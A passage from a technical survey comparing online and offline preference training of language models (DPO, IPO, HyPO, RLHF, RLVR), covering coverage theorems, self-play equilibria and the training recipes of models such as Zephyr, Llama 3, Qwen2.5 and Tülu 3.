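The same policy maximises its win rate against $\mu$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the SFT policy. When $\mu$ is the SFT policy, keeping that policy unchanged scores one half with no penalty, so the best policy must win at least half the time. This is the one-step improvement Tang and colleagues had in mind. The guarantee weakens when a different policy wrote the data. Copying $\mu$ would then score $\tfrac12-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}})$, and the best policy is only guaranteed to win at least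 that often. With $\beta=0.1$, the guaranteed win rate falls to zero once $\mu$ is at a KL divergence of 5 from the SFT policy, which is consistent with the earlier calculation for the strong policy's responses.

Tang and colleagues question the assumption that $\mu$ covers every response (full support). The variance and covariance above are averages over responses sampled from $\mu$, so the log-ratio of a response that $\mu$ never produces can take any value without changing the loss. Training then determines the relative probabilities of the covered responses but not their total probability, which is how an unjudged answer could end up with three quarters of the probability in the earlier three-response example.

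A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so full support holds in theory, but no dataset of realistic size covers every possible response. A response with a probability of one in a billion would appear, on average, about 0.0003 times among the 256,000 responses of a DeepMind run. Theorists measure how much this matters with a ratio instead of treating support as a yes-or-no question.

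### Coverage of every policy, or only of nearby ones

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by how much more probability a policy gives a response than the data source does. They assume that the SFT policy wrote the data. *Global coverage* requires a single constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every prompt, every response and every policy $\pi$. If the SFT policy writes a response once in 10,000 attempts and another policy writes it half the time, the ratio is 5,000. Because the condition includes policies that always give the SFT policy's rarest response, $C$ is astronomically large for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, and at least one of them must have a probability of $10^{-47}$ or less.

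*Local coverage* requires the same bound only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the SFT policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage. Unlike earlier counterexamples to DPO, their proof does not rely on unbounded rewards or deterministic preferences.

RLHF needs less data coverage than DPO because its KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, which must be freshly sampled to compute it. Suppose the reward model's scores all lie between $-R$ and $R$. The SFT policy then scores at least $-R$ on the penalised objective, and a policy at KL divergence $k$ from it scores at most $R-\beta k$. The best policy is therefore at a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$, so only policies within that distance matter. DPO's loss contains the same $\beta$ but is computed only on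 stored responses. If the SFT policy never writes a particular response, a DPO policy can give that response almost all the probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite, and still have a perfect loss.

Local coverage is also a demanding condition. Song and colleagues note that within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$, the ratio for a response with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ can reach about $\exp(\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x))$. For $\varepsilon=2$ and a response that the new policy writes 10% of the time, that is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. They show that RLHF needs less data coverage, by an amount that depends on the SFT policy.

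The theory suggests a remedy called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and uses fresh samples only to estimate the KL penalty, so nobody has to judge the new responses. On TL;DR, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and stayed closer to the SFT policy. It also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on UltraFeedback. These results suggest that some of the benefit of sampling during training doesn't depend on judging the new samples.

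Song and colleagues also show that a fall in the winners' probability can be a sign of successful generalisation. Suppose a policy can only learn how much weight to put on quality, so that each response's probability is multiplied by $e^{\theta q}$, where $q$ is its quality. Three responses have qualities 1, 2 and 3 and start with equal probabilities, and the data contain only the first two. Learning from that one comparison might raise $\theta$ to 2. The probability of the winner, which has quality 2, then drops from 33% to 12%, while that of the best response, which nobody judged, rises to 87%. A policy that learned about the two responses separately, without using quality to relate them to the third, could just as easily have moved the probability to a worse response.

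The theorems compare DPO and IPO with reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. They do not cover methods that apply a contrastive loss to freshly labelled pairs, such as DeepMind's online IPO. Song and colleagues left methods of this kind, including OAIF, to future work.

### Coverage that improves with each round

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse online DPO directly in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They track how coverage changes as the policy that generates the data improves, whereas earlier theory treated coverage as a fixed property of the data.

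The policies take the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of a response and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$, whose size is at most $R$. The target is the ideal RLHF policy, with weights $\theta^*$. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the judge applies the true preferences. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under the SFT policy and under the target policy. If the target policy's responses differ mainly in tone but the SFT policy's responses all have the same tone, pairs from the SFT policy give little information about which tone is preferred.

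In each round, the current policy generates a batch of pairs, the judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. The first batch needs roughly $C$ pairs to make up for the SFT policy's poor coverage. The fitted policy is then closer to the target than the SFT policy was, so its responses vary in more relevant ways. This makes the next batch of the same size more informative and the next fit more accurate. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size.

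No such improvement is available to a learner whose pairs all come from the SFT policy. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every possible offline method, including methods nobody has invented yet. To bring the error in the weights down to $\varepsilon$, the two approaches need, up to constants and logarithms,

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{online}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

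With $R=10$, $C$ can be about $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ in the worst case. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the offline learner then needs 2.2 million pairs and the online learner about 100,000. Bad coverage raises both numbers, but it adds more pairs to the offline learner's total with every gain in precision.

These counts illustrate how the requirements scale and aren't estimates for a real model. The online guarantee contains a factor of $52e^{4\beta R}$, which is about 2,800 when $\beta R=1$, and further factors that grow with the number of features. The lower bound also describes the worst case. Offline learning needs this much data for some SFT policies, but may not for the one behind a given chat assistant.

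However, Kim and colleagues also show in the paper that well-chosen fixed data can replace most of the rounds of sampling. Before training, they construct a fixed distribution of responses that together vary in every feature that matters. When half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the SFT policy's coverage. But constructing the distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, so the method in its present form can't be used for open-ended text.

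Their experiments use the same judge for online and offline training. On TL;DR, the online Pythia-1.4B policy trained on new samples in each of five rounds, while the offline policy made five passes through the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the online policy kept improving, while the offline policy stopped improving and declined after its first pass. For general chat, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score of 31.97. Online DPO reached 39.83, 43.16 and 45.44 after one, two and three rounds, and offline DPO reached 41.26 after three passes. The TL;DR result is consistent with the theory but doesn't isolate the effect it predicts, because the online policy saw five times as many different pairs. The theorem assumes equal numbers of pairs, so a matching experiment would give the offline policy five batches from the SFT policy.

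Kim and colleagues also explain why the choice of reference policy matters in online training. Some methods replace the reference with the latest policy after each round. If every round finds the ideal policy for reward $r$, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}\exp(Kr/\beta)$. This has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$, and the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring response. One such method, REBEL, peaked at 43.81 on AlpacaEval in round three and fell to 42.90 by round five, while a corrected version was still rising at 44.07. The differences are small, but the argument is relevant to the protein and mathematics experiments described earlier. The online runs in those experiments updated their reference policy and the offline runs didn't, so part of the online advantage may have come from a weaker penalty.

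### When judging is easier to learn than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from the puzzle behind DeepMind's comparison and ask why training through a reward model should work better than training directly on the same preference pairs that the reward model learned from.

Under ideal conditions, training on a model's own samples provably has no advantage over training on fixed preference pairs. Suppose the reward models a developer could train express the same set of rewards as the policies do when DPO treats them as reward models. Fitting a reward model or a policy to the pairs then maximises the same likelihood over the same set, so both methods find the same reward. Reinforcement learning next looks for the policy that best matches this reward, which is the one DPO already found. The version of the proof with a reference policy also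 assumes that the set of policies contains the ideal solution. If it doesn't, DPO picks the policy that best fits the verdicts on the stored pairs, while RLHF picks the one with the highest penalised reward on its own responses.

This theorem holds whatever the data's coverage. It seems to contradict the work of Song and colleagues because the proofs allow different reward models. When the sets of policies and reward models match, every badly behaved policy that fits the pairs has a corresponding reward model that fits them equally well but gives enormous scores to unseen responses. Reinforcement learning against that reward model would find the same bad policy. RLHF's advantage in the coverage theorems depends on bounded rewards.

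In practice, developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so a difference in size can't explain why online training wins. Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward model has a simpler function to learn. For many problems, checking an answer takes a simpler procedure than producing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Training would then produce a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning would return a policy that is optimal for it, without having to search policies that are optimal only for complicated reward models. Offline training has no such restriction, so it needs more data to choose among all policies. Swamy and colleagues also prove that if offline training could somehow be limited to policies that are optimal for simple reward models, it would find the same policy as RLHF.

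*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also explains why writing should be harder when a policy and a reward contain the same information. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to score each next token $a$ after a partial response $s$, and for the ideal policy that score is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ continuing }(s,a)}\exp\big(r(x,y)\big).$$

Computing this quantity from the reward requires summing over every possible completion of the response. Reinforcement learning approximates this sum, while a policy trained offline has to learn its result directly from the preference pairs.

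The experiments trained Pythia models on TL;DR. Every run used the DPO loss and the same settings, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with human-written ones for 600 prompts. The table shows average win rates over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not tested |
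| DPO on the SFT policy's samples | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on that policy's samples | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The samples improved the policy even after offline DPO had used the human judgments, so the reward model had learned something from the pairs that the policy had not. But in the paper's "online" DPO, all the sampling happened before training. The policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Sampling during training, as in DeepMind's experiments, therefore can't explain the gain. The gain may come from the reward model, from the closeness of the data to the policy, or from the contrast between the best and worst of 25 summaries.

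Other results fit the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the small model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, so the extra samples are unlikely to help simply by making optimisation easier.

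The more telling tests used tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. If the explanation is right, online training should stop helping on them. One test limited summaries to two words, which left almost nothing to plan. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round on the policy's own samples raised this only to 23.2%. Another test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the models couldn't see. A model would have to know the reference to judge by this measure, and could then write it out. A round on the policy's own samples changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it to 0.358.

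Both predictions were correct, but other explanations lead to the same predictions. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the stored pairs cover them much better, and the coverage theorems would also predict a small gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict overlap with a text it was not given, so it was probably inaccurate. Online training does poorly in any case when the model labeling the preferences is inaccurate, as Guo and colleagues found with their smallest annotator.

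*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes the lower accuracy of policies as judges to their having to learn something harder, equivalent to learning to write. This conflicts with earlier evidence that Razin and colleagues' policy learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles without learning to write them. The conflict doesn't undermine the paper's main proposal, which concerns the policy that training finally produces, but a different explanation is needed for why policies judge poorly.

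Swamy and colleagues don't think the whole gap comes from weak regularisation offline, which is the failure the coverage theorems identify. Adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, narrows the gap to fully online methods without closing it. SimPO, an offline method, does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. In Swamy and colleagues' own comparison, the online and offline runs differed even though they used the same form of regularisation.

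### A game between the policy and itself

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues at DeepMind based their explanation on the fact that online IPO keeps changing its opponent, which the explanations based on coverage and the simplicity of judging do not use. Their paper, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, published two months before Tang and colleagues' paper, showed that online IPO with a preference model searches for the equilibrium of a game that the policy plays against itself.

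In this game, two players each choose a policy. A player's score is the chance that its response wins, minus $\beta$ times its policy's KL divergence from the SFT policy. At the equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its policy. The best reply to an opponent $\mu$ is the offline IPO policy from the start of this section, so a policy that is the best reply to itself must satisfy

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\pi\mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

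The policy now appears on both sides. A fixed dataset has a fixed $\mu$ and defines only the best reply to it.

Online IPO moves towards this equilibrium because of how its gradient averages out. Take both responses from the current policy and, as in OAIF, ignore the effect of the parameters on which pairs turn up. A policy's average log-probability gradient over its own responses is zero, so most terms cancel, and what remains is

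$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{IPO}}\big]=-\frac{4}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[p(\pi_\theta\succ\bar\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}})\Big],$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a frozen copy of the current policy. Each step therefore raises the policy's win rate against its present self and applies the true KL penalty. This also fills the space that Song and colleagues left for later work. Online IPO controls the same KL divergence as RLHF, although its loss looks just like the offline one. With pairs from any other policy, the terms don't cancel and the equation fails.

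A changing opponent matters because good and excellent responses beat a weak opponent almost equally often. Suppose responses are poor, good or excellent, with Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 3 and 6. Against a poor response, a good one wins 95.3% of the time and an excellent one 99.8%. With $\beta=0.1$, that small difference multiplies the odds of producing an excellent response rather than a good one by only 1.6. Against a good response, the win rates are 50% and 95.3%, and the same formula gives a factor of about 92. The table compares the two ideal policies when the SFT policy's responses are mostly poor.

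| Policy | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Offline IPO on the SFT policy's pairs | 8.2% | 72.7% | 19.0% |
| Equilibrium | 21.5% | 14.9% | 63.6% |

The equilibrium policy beats the offline one 64% of the time. Against the SFT policy, however, the offline policy does slightly better, winning 88% of comparisons while the equilibrium policy wins 86%. The choice of opponent can therefore determine which method looks better. Tang and colleagues measured every policy against a strong baseline that had been trained online, which in this example would favour the equilibrium policy. The example assumes perfect optimisation and full coverage, so the two methods lead to different policies even with ideal data.

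Online IPO moves toward an equilibrium determined by the preferences of whichever judge labels the pairs. In DeepMind's simulation that judge was the proxy model, so a policy could keep getting closer to the equilibrium while its responses scored lower and lower under the golden model. The theory describes this equilibrium but doesn't predict over-optimization.

### What each theory predicts for the shuffled replay

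Tang and colleagues concluded that coverage can't explain the gap, because a policy trained on shuffled data from an online run did much worse than the policy trained online. Song and colleagues and Kim and colleagues base their explanations on coverage, but they mean something different by the word. In the experiment, the shuffled data contained the same set of responses as the whole online run. The theorems concern how well the distribution behind the training pairs covers a particular policy, such as the current one or the target.

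In the original order, each batch comes from the current policy, so the ratio of the two distributions is 1. After shuffling, a batch comes on average from a mixture of all 4,000 versions of the policy. The mixture gives any response at least 1/4,000 of the probability that a single version gave it, so the ratio for those versions can be as high as 4,000. Shuffling therefore leaves coverage over the whole run unchanged but worsens coverage at each step. However, 4,000 is small by the standards of these theorems, and the theories give different predictions for what should happen next.

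| Explanation | Prediction for the shuffled replay | Observation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage (Song and colleagues) | No guarantee, because the policy can still drift to responses outside the run | The replay's good results on Chat Arena |
| Improving coverage (Kim and colleagues) | Close to online training, if the policy fits the data fully | The replay's failure, and the failure of the strong policy's responses |
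| Simple judges (Swamy and colleagues) | Order shouldn't matter, since the judge and the pairs are the same | The damage done by shuffling |
| Self-play (Calandriello and colleagues) | Worse as the shuffling increases | The replay's good results with the best-of-2 loss |

DeepMind's results conflict most sharply with Kim and colleagues' theory. In their algorithm, DPO fits the final policy to the last batch alone, and the earlier rounds only produce a policy that can generate that batch. Pairs generated by the finished online policy should therefore be the best possible data, but in DeepMind's test they barely improved the SFT policy. IPO's dependence on the opponent may explain some of this, since the theorem is about DPO. The rest probably comes from the theory's assumption that training finds the exact minimum in a model with fixed features. A neural network trained for a few thousand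 gradient steps from the SFT policy may never get near that minimum, in which case the responses it is trained on first affect the result.

The gradient equation for online IPO makes no such assumption, and it is the only one of these results in which the timing of each pair matters directly. It also fits the finding that a little shuffling did no harm, because a policy from a few steps ago is almost the same as the current one. It is weaker at explaining the results for the best-of-2 loss. With fresh samples, the average gradient of that loss also raises the policy's win rate against its current self, but without the KL penalty, so shuffling should hurt there too. It didn't, and the equation can account for this only if the policy changed so little during those runs that every version was nearly the same.

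HyPO's penalty could be used to test the coverage account against the self-play one. A developer could train on the shuffled dataset with the penalty added, using fresh unlabelled samples to estimate the KL divergence. This would restore the regularisation that Song and colleagues consider missing while leaving the pairs shuffled. The missing penalty would be the main cause of the gap if most of it closed, and the changing opponent would be the more likely cause if it stayed open.

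## Published training recipes since 2024

Developers who release a model often publish a technical report that describes who wrote the responses in the preference data, who judged them and how often the developer collected new ones. Most of the recipes below use the model's own samples somewhere in training, but several of the newest still include a DPO stage on fixed pairs.

### Zephyr's fixed dataset

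*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), from Hugging Face, is an influential example of the older approach of training on a fixed preference dataset. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. For each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, four language models had each written a response, and GPT-4 had scored them. The team used the highest-scoring response as the winner and picked the loser at random from the other three.

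Zephyr was trained on a fixed set of preference pairs containing no responses that it had generated itself. It went through the pairs three times, and the researchers considered it an advantage that training required no sampling. A run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama2-Chat, which was ten times larger and had been through RLHF, scored 6.86. Xwin-LM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on AI feedback, scored 6.19. The models differed in much more than their preference training, and Zephyr was weak at mathematics and coding. But a small team looking at these scores in 2023 had little reason to take on the extra work of sampling.

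### Four practices called "online"

Later recipes brought in the model's own samples in four ways, and people often call all of them "online".

The simplest recipe is to sample one batch of responses before DPO begins. Alibaba did this for Qwen2.5, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. The SFT model answered new questions in mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning, and the team checked its answers by methods such as running code and comparing them with reference answers. Using the responses that passed as winners and the rest as losers gave about 150,000 pairs, and the model trained on them once. The Qwen team calls this stage offline and says that preparing the training signal in advance helps with tasks that have a standard answer but are hard for a reward model to score.

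*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta repeated the process in six rounds, each with new human judgments. After each round, Meta gave annotators access to several of its models, and they compared responses from two of them at each turn of a conversation. They also rated how much better the preferred response was, and Meta discarded pairs in which the difference was small. Meta trained the reward model on preference data from all rounds so far, but used mainly the newest batches for DPO. Meta says this is because recent data more closely match the policy being trained.

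Llama 3's DPO pairs were still partly off-policy because they came from models trained on different data mixtures, and new supervised fine-tuning in each round changed the policy before DPO. Llama 3 also learned from its own samples during supervised fine-tuning. For many prompts, Meta generated 10 to 30 responses with the latest chat model and used the response with the highest reward model score as an example answer.

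The practice closest to DeepMind's experiments is continuous training against a learned judge, which Alibaba used for Qwen2, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). Alibaba first trained the model with DPO on a fixed dataset. In a second stage, it sampled several responses to each prompt from the current policy, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained on that pair with DPO. This is much like Guo and colleagues' OAIF, except that OAIF used a large language model as the judge instead of a reward model.

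For Qwen2.5, Alibaba replaced online DPO with GRPO. The model generated eight responses to each prompt and 2,048 responses in each episode. The batch size was also 2,048, so Alibaba apparently updated the model only once before generating new responses, which makes the training fully on-policy.

The Qwen team also tried to keep its reward model up to date by training it on responses from Qwen models at various stages of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues' proxy, which was not updated in this way, became less accurate as training went on. A good reward model is hard to identify in advance, though. Yang and colleagues found that a reward model's score on standard benchmarks did not predict how good a policy trained against it would become.

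Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not require a learned judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, calls the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The team collected about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Some were mathematics problems with known answers, and others were instructions with constraints that the response had to meet. The team then trained the policy with PPO, giving a reward of 10 for a correct response and nothing for any other. Adding a reward model's scores made the results noisier.

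In the Tülu 3 recipe, RLVR came after DPO and mainly improved the skills it targeted. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the grade-school mathematics score rose from 84.3 to 87.6, while the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 75.9 to 76.0. Over-optimization occurred here too. When the team weakened the KL penalty, the policy usually moved further from its starting point and its average score fell. The programs checked only a few kinds of task, so the reward did not penalize losses in the model's other abilities.

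RLVR uses no preference pairs, so its success can't show how best to learn from preferences. RLVR also isn't always strictly on-policy. The Tülu 3 team generated responses asynchronously, so each update used the second most recent batch. This delay was far shorter than the 100-step delay that did no visible harm in Meta's mathematics experiments.

Developers can use either answer checking or a learned judge with both fixed data and fresh samples. Qwen2.5 trained on a fixed batch of checked answers and on continuously generated samples scored by a learned judge. Tülu 3 used GPT-4o to judge a fixed dataset and programs to check fresh samples.

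### Why some developers keep fixed pairs

For Tülu 3's direct preference optimization (DPO) stage, the team sampled four responses per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate them. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 response pairs. The team labelled 19,444 of them, about 7%, as on-policy, meaning that one of the two responses came from Tülu's own supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. In a separate test, adding on-policy pairs gave better average results than using only other models' responses.

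The team also compared DPO with PPO, using one set of preference pairs to train both the DPO policy and PPO's reward model. This resembles Tang and colleagues' comparison, except that the two policies used different algorithms. On average, PPO performed slightly worse than DPO. It also took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one machine for DPO. The team had trained the reward model only once and had not tuned it, so the result is weak evidence of what PPO could achieve. Even so, the team chose DPO for most of its preference training based on this result.

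Meta's researchers tried PPO and other on-policy algorithms for Llama 3, but chose DPO because they found that it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. They added a supervised fine-tuning term on the winning responses to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, to keep those responses from becoming less likely.

The Allen Institute gives a different reason for using DPO in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its developers describe DPO as a way to gain abilities beyond what supervised fine-tuning can provide, whereas Zephyr's developers had used it mainly to make a model follow users' intentions. Olmo's developers had example answers that no longer improved the model through imitation, but they could still improve it by pairing those answers with much worse ones and training on the contrast with DPO. The idea comes from Geng and colleagues' work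 on delta learning.

A fixed preference dataset is easy to reuse. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on the preference pairs from Olmo 3. In each pair, the preferred response is a chain of reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected response comes from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so neither comes from the model being trained.

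DPO at first made Instella-MoE less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. The cause seems to have been its mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks and extra training rules keep the load on the subnetworks even. The developers had set those rules for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. When they switched the rules off during DPO, the model's responses improved and it kept its reasoning ability. The same recipe had not caused this problem in a standard model.

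Pairs from one strong and one weak model may teach the policy to recognise the two models' styles instead of what makes an answer good. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested pairs from a 4-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using prompts from an existing preference dataset. Across six sets of results, the average change on seven benchmarks ranged from -2.99% to +1.64%, and three of the averages were negative. The researchers also built a dataset with several models on each side of the pairs, which makes it harder to pick the winner by style alone.

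Fixed pairs can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes a DPO stage for a model that plans an investigation, searches for evidence and writes a report. The developers picked out the most important decisions in completed research sessions. Each training example contains a session up to one such decision, followed by a better and a worse continuation. Some pairs train the model to search before it answers, and others train it to keep its reports closer to the evidence. The developers call this stage an off-policy warm start because it gets the model used to its research tools before reinforcement learning begins.

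A warm start makes sense if the model would rarely behave well on its own. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, argue that outside data can teach a model behaviour it would not yet produce reliably, while training on its own samples corrects the mistakes it makes. Tülu 3's results give some support to starting from a better model. RLVR reached the same rewards from the SFT model as from the DPO model, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point, and a stronger starting model usually did better on test problems.

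The table compares the stages described so far.

| Model and stage | Who wrote the responses | Who or what judged them | How often they were replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO | Four other models per prompt | GPT-4 | Never |
| Llama 3, DPO | Meta's best models from earlier rounds | Human annotators | Every round, for six rounds |
| Qwen2, online DPO | Current policy | Reward model | Every episode |
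| Tülu 3, DPO | Mostly other models | GPT-4o | Never |
| Tülu 3, RLVR | Policy from one batch earlier | Programs that check answers | Continuously |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | SFT model | Answer checks, with human and automated review | Never |
| Qwen2.5, GRPO | Current policy | Reward model | Every episode |
| Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE, DPO | A large and a small Qwen3 model | No judge, since the large model's response wins | Never |

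### How much the DeepMind papers contributed

DeepMind's work could have influenced the Llama 3 and Qwen2 reports, which appeared in July 2024, after Guo and colleagues' paper in February and Tang and colleagues' in May. But Meta presents Llama 3's six rounds of human annotation and training as a continuation of the method it used for Llama 2 in 2023, and six rounds would have been hard to fit between May and July.

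Large laboratories had been training on fresh samples even longer. In their 2023 comparison, Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama2-Chat as RLHF models, and standard RLHF trains on samples drawn from the current policy. Part of the apparent industry-wide shift is therefore probably smaller developers adopting a practice that larger ones had never abandoned.

Citations provide little evidence of influence either. The Qwen2.5 report cites neither DeepMind paper. It credits DPO to Rafailov and colleagues and GRPO to *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. Where the Qwen2 report describes online DPO, the method most like OAIF, it cites sources for the loss and the optimizer but not for sampling from the current policy. The Tülu 3 team justify their on-policy pairs with their own experiment and credit UltraFeedback for their way of building preference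 data. Missing citations are only weak evidence against influence, because engineers may know a result without citing it or may have learned it from later work.

OAIF's influence is clearer in software. TRL includes a trainer for online DPO, and He and colleagues used TRL's code to compare OAIF with offline DPO. The trainer makes the method easier for researchers to try, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the method to train a widely released model. There is better evidence for offline DPO, since Zephyr's developers say they used TRL.

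Other causes explain more of the change, and checkable rewards are probably the most important. A developer who wants to reward correct solutions to mathematics problems will usually choose reinforcement learning, which trains the model on fresh samples of its own. The Tülu 3 team describe RLVR as a simpler form of earlier methods for improving reasoning, and those methods were unrelated to the gap between online and offline preference training.

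Meta's work on code shows why a checker is useful. Training the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters) on its own generated data did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran and tested the generated programs, had the model correct its mistakes, and kept only the conversations whose code passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them. Meta used this data for supervised fine-tuning, so the results can't be compared directly with DeepMind's experiments.

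Sampling also became faster. Meta more than doubled the speed of its rejection sampling (the step that picks the best of 10 to 30 responses) with PagedAttention, which wastes less GPU memory while a model generates text. The Tülu 3 team also used PagedAttention.

Reinforcement learning still required considerable compute. Tülu 3's final RLVR run took 520 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 80 for DPO, and 2,880 for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,216. The actual difference is somewhat smaller, because the team released checkpoints from before the end of the RLVR runs, and the DPO figures leave out the work of generating and judging the pairs. Alibaba limited reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Turbo, which can read very long documents, to short prompts, citing the compute needed to train on long ones and the lack of suitable reward models.

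Public preference datasets also became less useful as open models improved, because the models could already write better answers than the datasets contained. The Tülu 3 team's own preference data beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one. They suspect the gain was bigger for the larger model because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models less capable than the one they were training. Developers have responded both by sampling from their own models, as Alibaba did, and by collecting answers from stronger ones.

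None of these recipes isolates the effect of fresh samples. Meta updated its fine-tuning data, reward model and preference pairs together in each round. Qwen2.5's two stages used different tasks, judges and algorithms, as did Tülu 3's. Closed laboratories disclose even less, and the label "RLHF" does not specify how often a developer collected new judgments or retrained the reward model.

Developers also choose methods based on their budgets, deadlines and existing software, so a method's popularity doesn't show that it trains better models.
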